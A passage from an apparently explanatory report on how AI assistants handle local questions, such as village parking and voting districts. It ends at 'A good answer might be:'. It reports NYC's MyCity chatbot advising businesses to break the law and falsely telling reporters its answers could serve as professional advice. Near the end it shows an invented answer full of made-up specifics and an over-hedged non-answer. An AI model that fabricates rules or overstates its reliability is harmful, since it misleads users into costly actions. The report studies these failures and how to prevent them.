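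Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to websites that seemed to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, surprised that ChatGPT had used it, corrected the mistake. One person's error could reach voters this way even though the state publishes the right answer. A similar site about small-town parking could also mislead an assistant, and fewer people would be likely to notice.

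Most guides included a warning or pointed voters to an official lookup tool, but often only after hundreds of words of partly wrong detail. These tools are better than ordinary web search for finding a voter's district, because a district is an area on a map and software can match an address to it without relying on someone's description of the boundary. An assistant could check the same way whether a stretch of Mill Street lies inside the village, and so whether the village's parking ban applies there.

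The investigation drew addresses from every county, which gives a county of a few thousand people far more weight than its population would, so the result isn't a national error rate for voters. That weighting is an advantage for small-town questions, although many rural counties lie entirely within one district, which makes the district easier to find.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

One possible solution to the problem of unreliable websites is to restrict a chatbot to official sources. New York City tried something close to this in October 2023, when it launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, its online portal for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city said it would give owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city business pages.

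In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026) republishes that investigation and describes the following chatbot errors, including some that a housing lawyers' group found.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
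| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a law the city council passed in 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Does the law limit residential rents? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| Can a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal ban |

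Even a business-only chatbot needed rules from more than one level of government, since the cash rule comes from the city and the funeral rule from a federal agency. New rules caused errors too. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, asked whether shops must post an item's full price, including any credit-card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot answered no, but a law that took effect that February required it.

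The Markup didn't establish why the chatbot failed. It often gave answers without links, so it may not have found a relevant page and may have relied on information stored in the model. Its answer about cash was "yes", with the added claim that no regulation in New York City required businesses to accept it. A chatbot could make this error by searching for a rule, finding none and concluding that none exists. An assistant that finds no parking ban for Mill Street should be especially careful, because an ordinance may exist but be missing from its search results.

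A developer who judged the chatbot's accuracy by whether its repeated answers agreed would have missed its error about vouchers. When ten members of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer, though the chatbot once gave a reporter the correct one.

The city kept the chatbot online. Its technology office said the chatbot was a pilot and had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and one of his advisers compared the errors to the early mistakes of MapQuest, an online map service. The city also added a more prominent warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

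Over the following months, the city improved some answers and seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it widened the chatbot's scope again, to cover city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing after more than two years of work and did not consistently give accurate answers.

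In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save money. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, a tiny part of the city's $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that by February 4 the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its main website.

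The city has kept trying AI for local questions, and by October 2026 it had added AI search to the app for 311, its service for information and complaints. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) described a frustrating attempt to use the search after a sewer backup filled an apartment building with a foul smell. One resident's experience doesn't show how often the search gets city rules wrong.

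## Sending the user to a local source

Suppose an assistant has found a page about winter parking and is 90% sure that a visitor's car can stay on Mill Street overnight. It can give that answer, refer the visitor to the village office, or do both. The right choice depends on how sure the assistant is, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how useful the referral would be.

### When to answer and when to refer

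Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and a referral be worth r. Normally r is less than 1, because the user has to make a call or open a page and may not get through. If the answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. Answering alone therefore beats referring alone only if

p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

If no useful referral exists, r is 0 and the threshold is c/(1 + c), the same as under the grading penalty described earlier.

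These numbers are illustrative. For the parking rule, take c = 4, because a tow costs far more than a correct answer saves, and r = 0.6, because the village office can usually settle the question. The threshold is 4.6/5, or 92%. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 from referring, so the assistant should refer. If the visitor asks for a good bakery instead, a wrong tip does little harm, so c might be 0.2. A referral is also worth less, perhaps 0.3, since few people would phone around to find a bakery. The threshold is then 0.5/1.2, or 42%, so an assistant that is 50% sure should name the bakery.

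Whether it helps to give both an answer and a referral depends on what the visitor does next. Suppose the visitor has a 70% chance of reaching someone who knows about the parking, and the time and trouble of calling reduce the referral's value by 0.1, to 0.6. A visitor who can't get through gains nothing from the referral, but can fall back on the assistant's answer if the assistant gave one too.

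| Chance the answer is right | Answer alone | Refer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

With these numbers, it is best to give the answer and suggest a call when the assistant is between 80% and 97% sure. Below 80%, the visitor is better off without the answer. Above 97%, the call isn't worth making.

This assumes that the visitor calls before relying on the answer, but some people will read "yes" and park. At 90% confidence, giving both an answer and a referral is better than giving a referral alone only if more than 40% of visitors still call.

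An assistant should make this choice separately for the rule and the closure, because its confidence in each may differ greatly. It also needs a realistic value for p. Models' stated confidence is unreliable, so a developer could use the assistant's measured accuracy on similar questions about small towns.

### How often assistants refer voters to the right office

States United tested whether AI products refer people to the office responsible for the answer. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT how to register to vote in six states and when the next elections were there. They collected 497 answers, and found a factual error in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they asked a longer list of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, including where to vote, how to vote by mail and who was running. They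 checked the factual claims in 402 answers against official state sites and found no errors.

They also recorded whether each answer mentioned the state's election website and whether it linked directly to it.

| Product | Polling place: mentioned | Polling place: linked | Other questions: mentioned | Other questions: linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.2% | 82.4% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Google, written summaries | 100% | 66.7% | 50% | 26.4% |
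| Google, links only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The polling-place samples were small. Judging from the published percentages, 15 of 17 ChatGPT answers and all nine Google summaries mentioned the site. Even so, the gap between ChatGPT's 88.2% and 33.6% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the voter's address, both products could do little except point to the state's lookup tool, and States United attributes the gap to this. So they seem to have referred people most reliably when they couldn't answer at all. They did much worse when they could produce an answer that looked complete but wasn't. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Under nearly every condition tested, no answer about candidates linked to the state election site, where a voter could have found the full list. ChatGPT's answers about races for governor instead averaged 5.6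 links to Wikipedia.

Google's switch to bare links partway through the study removed the guidance but kept some useful links. In the signed-out browser, the new lists included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, so a voter could often still have reached an official page. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, its response mentioned accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. That response is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a model has no special access to its maker's decisions.

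One of States United's recommendations would still apply after such a change. When people ask Claude about elections, Anthropic displays a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so it appears even if the model doesn't refer the user to a local source. A similar banner for parking questions would be harder to build, because the developer would need a current directory of thousands of village offices.

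The study didn't measure whether voters followed the referrals. It also covered a subject on which every state has an obvious office to name, so referral rates could easily be lower for questions about village parking.

### Why one study found no errors and another found many

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 figure of 29% flawed answers includes incomplete answers, which made up more than half of the flawed ones. States United recorded omissions separately from errors, so an answer that left out half the candidates for governor could still count as free of errors.

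De la Fuente and colleagues judged 12% of answers outdated or inaccurate, but their questions were harder than States United's. Eight of the 15 questions for each state dealt with its particular procedures or with recent and expected changes, whereas States United mostly asked basic questions such as the date of the general election. De la Fuente and colleagues also counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic, and they tested six models, while States United tested two products. The choice of states probably explains some of the difference in results, although both studies included Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

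Arizona changed the date of its primary in early 2026, so the old date could have been right when States United asked and wrong by June.

The 0% is therefore not a reliable estimate of ChatGPT's general error rate on voting. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

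### Matching the source to the question

States United recommends state election sites because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes should appear there first. For other local questions too, the best source is usually whoever makes the decision or sees the condition directly.

| Part of the question | Best source | What that source may not know |
|---|---|---|
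| Does the village allow overnight parking in winter? | The village clerk, or the current ordinance | Whether crews will clear the street tonight |
| Is Mill Street closed tonight? | Public works, the police or the festival organisers | Where residents park instead |
| Where do residents leave their cars? | Residents, shopkeepers or a local forum | Whether parking there is legal |

The agency that manages the land can report a trail closure, and a shop can confirm its own hours. A tourist office isn't the best source for every question, even though its job is to answer visitors. It doesn't write the parking ordinance, and the tourism page for Saranac Lake's carnival had dates that conflicted with the local newspaper's.

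Know-how needs a different kind of source, because no office is responsible for it. On a forum, other residents can object to a bad tip. But a tip can also stay up for years after it stops being true, so the date of the post matters. Residents may disagree because their circumstances differ. Someone with a small car may recommend a lot where a pickup won't fit, and someone who leaves for work at five may never have seen the plough arrive at six. An assistant that finds such a disagreement should pass on the reasons instead of counting votes.

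Following a popular tip can also be illegal. Even if ten residents park behind the bakery, the owner can still have a visitor's car towed. An assistant should check a tip against the rules, or at least tell the visitor to ask the owner.

### What a usable referral contains

Telling a visitor to "check with local authorities" leaves them to work out which office to contact, how to reach it and what to ask. A usable referral names the office and the part of the question it can answer. It includes a phone number or page from the office's own site and the hours when staff are available. It also helps to suggest a specific question, such as "Will crews clear Mill Street before 8 a.m. on Sunday?" A clerk who is asked only "Can I park on Mill Street?" may quote the ordinance without mentioning the festival.

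The most damaging mistake is a wrong phone number. In 2025, Barry Smethurst, in the UK, asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant how to contact a train company, and it gave him a private individual's number (OECD, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, 2025). Gizmodo (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Both numbers were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught the error.

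Helpdesk staff can pass on the same mistake. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, a blog post from someone at the company Secret Lab, says that staff at the Australian bank CBA used ChatGPT to find another business's phone number for a customer, and gave the customer the number of one of Secret Lab's directors instead. This is only the company's account, but it shows that a referral to a human doesn't guarantee a better source, because the human may ask a chatbot.

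A wrong number can also lead to fraud. In 2024, a chatbot confirmed that a scammer's phone number belonged to Meta's support line (Willison, 2024). Willison argued that no number of disclaimers would prevent such misunderstandings.

A developer can prevent many of these errors with ordinary software. Before the assistant displays a phone number, a program can check whether it appears on the office's official site. If it doesn't, the assistant should give the office's name and web page without a number. This won't help if the official page is out of date, but it stops the model from supplying a number from memory.

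Sending someone to the wrong office is less dangerous but very common, even without AI. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, found that its live chat received many queries that were another organisation's responsibility. It added a digital assistant that redirects these queries and answers routine ones with prepared text. When the assistant can't answer, it collects the person's name, phone number and email, plus a map link if the location matters, and passes everything to a live adviser, so the person doesn't have to find another number and the adviser knows where the problem is.

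Outside chat hours, Network Rail's assistant opens a case for staff to review later. That works well for a broken fence but not for a car that must be off the street by 2 a.m. If the village office is closed and nobody else can help, a referral is nearly useless that night, and the confidence needed to answer a parking question falls from 92% to 80%. An assistant that is less than 80% sure still shouldn't guess, but it can suggest something that is safe either way, such as a lot that the village lists as open overnight. A recorded message like the one in Cold Spring is especially useful because drivers can call it in the evening, when they need to know.

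### When the local authority is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the office is always right. If the clerk gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and the visitor acts on it, getting through is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 instead of 1. The referral is then worth 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.43, and the threshold for answering alone falls from 92% to about 89%. A small error rate at the office makes a referral noticeably less valuable, but the assistant still shouldn't answer on a hunch.

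Official pages can also be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues urge election offices to check their sites for old PDFs and pages from past elections, because chatbots may treat them as current. A village has fewer staff for this than a state election office.

An ordinance can even contain mistakes from the day the council passes it. In December 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT data centre rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council approved the ordinance 3–0 in March, and one member praised the work without knowing who had written it. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reconstructed these events from 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that Spell released in response to a public records request.

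The ordinance allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet only in light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) also reported the missing district, but both articles draw on Transformer's investigation, so they aren't independent confirmation. In a public notice that May, the city acknowledged that it needed to do more work on how the ordinance fits its zoning regulations, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance.

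The heavy industrial district may have come from the DeKalb rules, or ChatGPT may have added it. If it came from DeKalb, the mistake is similar to a model giving a village the parking hours of a bigger town nearby, but in this case the council passed the mistake into law.

ChatGPT also drafted a Kingsland ordinance on preventing water from flowing back into the public supply. The ordinance set a registration fee of $25 a year, but the city's water superintendent told Transformer that the fee should have been a one-time charge. An assistant that quoted the ordinance correctly would still contradict the official who knows the subject best. If it finds both the ordinance and the superintendent's statement, it should mention both and refer the resident to the office that bills for the fee. The superintendent's view doesn't change the ordinance, but it gives the resident a good reason to ask before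 paying a second time.

Spell told Transformer that a person reviews every ordinance, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). But the council didn't know that ChatGPT had drafted the text, so its members had no particular reason to look for a borrowed zoning district. Staff in other cities use chatbots too, but most of the logs described in OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) were of mundane tasks, such as debugging code or softening the tone of an email.

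AI drafting doesn't make an ordinance less binding, and people make drafting mistakes without AI. An assistant should still refer users to the clerk for questions about the rule, but it shouldn't treat an official text as proof that the rule makes sense or that the city enforces it as written.

### Local pages that AI wrote

In September 2026, the former mayor of Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, launched an unofficial website about the city council. Kenny Bell's site, City Hall Record, uses ChatGPT. Deputy Mayor Kim Smith warned residents at a council meeting and on social media not to depend on it. Letts (2026) reported in *Deputy mayor warns against accuracy of former mayor's AI-based website* that Smith encouraged people to take an interest in the council's work but objected to presenting an AI-generated site as "an authoritative record".

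Smith has a point about the site's authority, although a sitting deputy mayor also has an interest in how people follow the council. A site like Bell's can still be useful, because few residents will read a long set of minutes and a summary may lead them to the decision they care about. An assistant could also use the site to learn which meeting to look up, and then cite the council's own minutes. If the minutes aren't online, it should refer the resident to the city clerk and say that it has seen only a summary.

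Other AI-written pages contain very little information specific to the place they describe. LLMpedia, an openly AI-generated encyclopedia, has an entry on Iqaluit's council. The entry's section on committees lists planning, public works, recreation and heritage, which would suit almost any Canadian city. The City of Iqaluit's *Council Members Receive Portfolios* (2023) names the chairs of several committees, including one that reviews taxis. The city's notice is older and may be out of date, but someone with a complaint about a taxi fare would learn more from it.

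A page can be full of local detail and still have no local author. The website We-News credits its Nunavut coverage to Leah Qammaniq, supposedly an Inuk journalist raised in the North. Nunatsiaq News' *'The theft is blatant'* (2026) reported that Qammaniq doesn't exist and is one of 121 AI "journalists" whose articles repackage other outlets' reporting. The local details came from northern newsrooms, including Nunatsiaq News itself. An AI-generated image of a regional sports event didn't match the actual event, where only the walrus pull took place outdoors.

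Local names and a confident tone are therefore poor tests of a source. An assistant should look for the original report or document and for someone who can correct the page. We-News had neither. Its stories came from elsewhere, and when Nunatsiaq News wrote to its contact address, the message bounced. Three sites that copy one article count as one source, so their agreement shouldn't make an assistant more confident.

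### Whether models should absorb residents' knowledge

If a model learned everything that residents know about parking, it would rarely need to refer visitors to them. This would help visitors, as well as newcomers who don't yet know anyone to ask. Residents would spend less time answering the same question. The town might also keep some knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a long-serving plough driver retires. A model without this knowledge may send people to the wrong lot, which doesn't help residents either.

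The people who supply local knowledge may get nothing in return. Paul Deegan, the president of News Media Canada, which represents the country's news publishers, called We-News's copying theft on an "industrial scale". He said that lawsuits are the only remedy and that many publishers can't afford them. Google has lobbied for a copyright exception for text and data mining in connection with AI training, and News Media Canada opposes such an exception.

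We-News is an extreme case, because it republishes other people's stories under an invented Inuk name. A model that learns where people park hasn't necessarily copied anyone's article, and copyright generally protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it. The economic harm could still be similar. If visitors learn about the closure from an assistant and never open the local paper, the paper may eventually be unable to pay the reporter who phones public works, and the assistant would lose its source too.

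Residents may also have good reasons to keep a tip among themselves. A free parking lot with twenty spaces may stay usable only because few outsiders know about it. Someone who mentions it to a neighbour on a town forum hasn't agreed to have an assistant recommend it to every festival visitor. Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker propose collecting residents' stories for AI systems, which at least starts with asking residents, but one person's consent doesn't mean the neighbours agree.

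These objections hardly apply to a parking ordinance, since the village wants every driver to know it. For local know-how, looking up a page when someone asks seems better than training a model on it. The assistant can credit the page and send readers to it, and the author can correct the tip or take it down. A model trained on the tip may keep repeating it after residents have started parking somewhere else.

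## Wording an answer that is only partly known

Suppose an assistant has found the hours of the overnight ban on the village's winter parking page. It has found nothing about a festival closure, and it has only the name of one lot as an alternative place to park. The assistant has to word its answer so that the visitor can tell which statements to rely on.

### What developers ask of their models

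OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version on October 29, 2026, which organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should cover the likely readings of an ambiguous request if it can and seek clarification as needed. Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

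*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI wanted models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, above all when a wrong answer could do serious harm. It also wanted them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. But guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec. OpenAI (2025) defined them as instructions that context alone can override, so a visitor who writes "just yes or no" might get an answer without its caveat.

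OpenAI has since tried to correct both too much caution and too little. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to one of ChatGPT's models that cut unnecessary caveats, and an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Anthropic's Claude models to be calibrated and forthright. Being forthright means volunteering information the user would probably want unless something outweighs it. The document rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and argues that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It warns that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might lead it to care more about covering itself than about the user. Training a model to end every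 parking answer with "check with the village" could have a similar effect.

This guidance leaves much undecided for local questions. Suppose a three-year-old forum post recommends the lot behind the bakery. A forthright assistant would pass the tip on, and a calibrated one would add that it is old, but neither principle determines whether the tip is too old to mention. A model can also be certain that a page gives the hours as 2 to 6 a.m. but very unsure whether the page is current, so a single confidence level doesn't cover both claims. Models also don't always follow the guidance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well they follow it.

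### How people respond to hedges

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on this. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some saw AI answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), some saw answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."), and others saw answers with no hedge. First-person hedges made people less confident in the engine and less likely to agree with its answers. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

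That result doesn't prove that impersonal hedges are useless, but there is another reason to avoid them for local questions. A visitor could take "It is unclear whether Mill Street will close" to mean that the village hasn't decided yet. With "I found no notice about a closure", the assistant reports only what its search turned up, which is all it knows.

Hedges help most when they match the model's real chance of being right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or short-answer questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated their accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people's estimates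 became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the result is at least as much about readers as about models.

To see why matching matters, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people follow 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones.

| What the assistant hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
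|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 18 |
| Everything | 48 | 12 |
| 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones | 69 | 13.5 |

Hedging every answer stops people from following six wrong answers, but it also leads them to ignore 24 more right ones. With selective hedging, people avoid three quarters as many wrong answers and ignore only an eighth as many additional right ones.

The most cautious wording may not be the most useful. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction, and to the best performance. But each of the six groups had only about 26 people, and losing a word game matters much less than having a car towed, so the study can't determine how cautious a parking answer should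 be.

### Numbers, words and repeated warnings

An assistant could write "probably" or "80%". People read verbal phrases loosely. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they took from phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the UN's climate panel. The participants' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding a numerical range to the phrase brought the estimates closer to the intended meaning.

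Stating uncertainty as a number need not reduce trust much either. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which admitting uncertainty reduced trust slightly, and mostly when the admission was in words. Neither study involved AI, however, and both used figures from experts who had estimated the uncertainty. A developer who has checked 1,000 parking answers and found 85% of them right can reasonably report that figure. If a model writes "I'm 85% sure" based only on its stated confidence, which is often unreliable, the figure looks like a measurement but isn't one.

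For a single question about Mill Street, the source and its date are usually more useful than a percentage. A visitor can't do much with "85%", but if they know the page is from 2023, they know to look for a newer one.

People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined and only partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people became much less likely to heed privacy warnings when installing phone apps. The decline was much smaller when the appearance of the warnings changed.

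People probably get used to a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every reply, as they do to repeated security warnings, although security warnings interrupt them and small print doesn't. A caveat that appears only when the assistant has found no closure notice is rarer, so people have less chance to get used to it. It also tells the visitor what to check.

A warning can make people more cautious without improving their decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered once on their own and again after seeing a language model's advice. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and others got guidance without a direct answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally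 did not help people rely on the model at the right times, because people also rejected good advice.

### Why an exact detail is convincing

"There is parking at 14 Mill Street" sounds better informed than "there is parking near the river". When a person is speaking, this is a reasonable inference, because people who give a street number have usually been there or looked it up, while people who don't know tend to stay vague. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people took precise estimates as a sign of confidence and preferred advisers who gave them.

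The inference fails with a language model, which can produce a street number as easily as a vague phrase.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which supporting explanations made 308 participants rely more on a model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

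In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people had more confidence in an estimate given in days than in the same estimate given in years. The difference disappeared when people had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the normal rules of conversation, such as not claiming more than one knows. Clearly labeling an address as a guess might therefore reduce the extra trust that its precision encourages. However, Zhang and Schwarz studied consumer estimates, whereas a visitor can type a street number into a map and no longer see the label while driving.

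### Marking each claim separately

A single hedge at the top of an answer can't describe statements that differ in reliability. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of the ban's hours, 60% sure that Mill Street will stay open on festival night, and 50% sure that the lot will have space. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%. "This is probably wrong" would be fair to the answer as a whole but would mislead the reader about the ban's hours, while "This is mostly right" would hide how uncertain the other two claims are.

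It is clearer to word each statement according to where it came from.

| Where the statement comes from | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Common knowledge about many places | "Many snowy towns ban overnight street parking in winter." |
| A source about this place, with its date | "The village's page, updated in November, bans street parking from 2 to 6 a.m." |
| An inference from that source | "That should include Mill Street." |
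| Nothing: the assistant looked and didn't find it | "I found no notice about a closure on Saturday." |

The assistant should give the date that is most relevant to the claim. The date the village updated a page is better evidence that somebody checked the hours than the date the assistant opened it, which shows only that the page was still online. If a page has no date, the assistant should say so, especially when reporting a closure.

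Common knowledge can mislead when a sentence joins it to a specific claim. In "Many towns ban overnight parking, so you can't park on Mill Street from 2 a.m.," the first part is true, but the assistant has no source for the hours. Putting the two in separate sentences makes it easier for the visitor, and for a developer checking the answers, to see which part has no source.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that marking individual claims helps. People who compared cars using a plain AI search tool often accepted its errors. In a second experiment, participants who saw colour-coded highlighting on statements that might be wrong spotted far more of the errors and made more accurate decisions. This differs from Bo, Wan and Anderson's result with highlighted words, possibly because a car's specifications are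 easy to look up once somebody knows which one to doubt, while a step in a logic puzzle is not. Parking hours are more like the car's specifications in this respect.

Marking only the doubtful claims, however, can make people trust the unmarked ones too much. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people news headlines, some of which carried warnings from fact-checkers. Warnings made the false headlines that carried them slightly less believable, but made unmarked false headlines more believable, since people could assume somebody had checked those. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed this effect. An assistant should likewise name its source for the claims it has checked, so that the visitor doesn't mistake an unmarked guess for a checked claim.

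### A labelled guess or no guess

People who design assistants disagree about how to handle a detail that seems likely but that the assistant can't confirm, such as the name of a lot that residents use.

Supporters of a labelled guess argue that the visitor has to park somewhere tonight and, if the assistant stays silent, will choose a spot with less information than the assistant has. A guess also gives the visitor something to check. If told "It may be the lot behind the library", they can drive past and read the sign or ask a shopkeeper a quick question. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend with expert knowledge who speaks frankly and trusts people to decide for themselves. Such a friend would mention the library lot even if they only half remembered it. On this view, an assistant that withholds the guess to protect the visitor underestimates an adult's ability to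 understand the word "may".

People who would rather an assistant say nothing than offer a labeled guess doubt that the label will reach the person who acts on it. A visitor may forget the "may", or leave it out when passing the parking lot's name to the rest of the group. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. A friend who guesses wrong misleads one person, while an assistant can send every festival visitor to the same wrong driveway. Some of the harm then falls on a resident who never saw the label, just as wrong phone numbers have sent strangers' calls to private individuals. An accurate label also depends on the model detecting that its answer is a guess, which it often fails to do.

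OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged guess can therefore turn out better or worse than no answer, and the ranking doesn't settle whether to guess because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If no answer is worth 0, a hedged right answer a, and a hedged wrong answer −b, guessing is better when the chance of being right is above b/(a + b). Suppose a is 0.8. For a question about a bakery, b might be 0.1, so the assistant should guess if it is more than about 11% sure. For a question about a parking space where a wrong guess could get the car towed, b might be 2 even with the hedge, so the assistant should guess only if it is more than about 71% sure.

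The value of b depends heavily on whether the visitor can discover the mistake before it does any harm. If the assistant guesses wrong about a public lot, the visitor can see the correct rule on a sign at the entrance. But if it guesses that a ban starts at 2 a.m. when it really starts at midnight, a visitor on an unsigned street will see nothing to correct the mistake. Phone numbers and section numbers are the worst things to guess, because a wrong one is useless to the visitor.

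The assistant can also often make the guess less specific. Saying "Villages like this often have a municipal lot that stays open overnight, so ask about one" gives the visitor most of the benefit of a guessed name without sending them to the wrong place. Leaving out the name seems right when the assistant knows only the general pattern. When it has a source, such as an old forum post that names the library lot, it should usually give the name, say how old the post is, and advise the visitor to read the sign.

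### Three answers about Mill Street

A visitor asks, on the Friday before the festival, whether they can leave a car on Mill Street overnight on Saturday. An assistant that invents what it doesn't know might write:

> Yes. Under section 215-14 of the village code, overnight parking on Mill Street is free after 6 p.m. The festival closes only Main Street. If Mill Street is full, residents use the 40-space lot behind number 18.

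Every sentence contains an exact detail for which the assistant had no source. The answer reads as if a local wrote it, so the visitor has no reason to call anyone to check, and could find the car gone on Sunday morning.

An over-hedged answer avoids all of those errors:

> Parking rules vary by location and may change during winter weather and special events. I can't verify the local rules, so it's best to check posted signs and contact the local authorities before parking.

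The answer would apply to any street in any snowy town. The visitor still doesn't know which authority to contact or that the village has a published winter ban.

A good answer might be:

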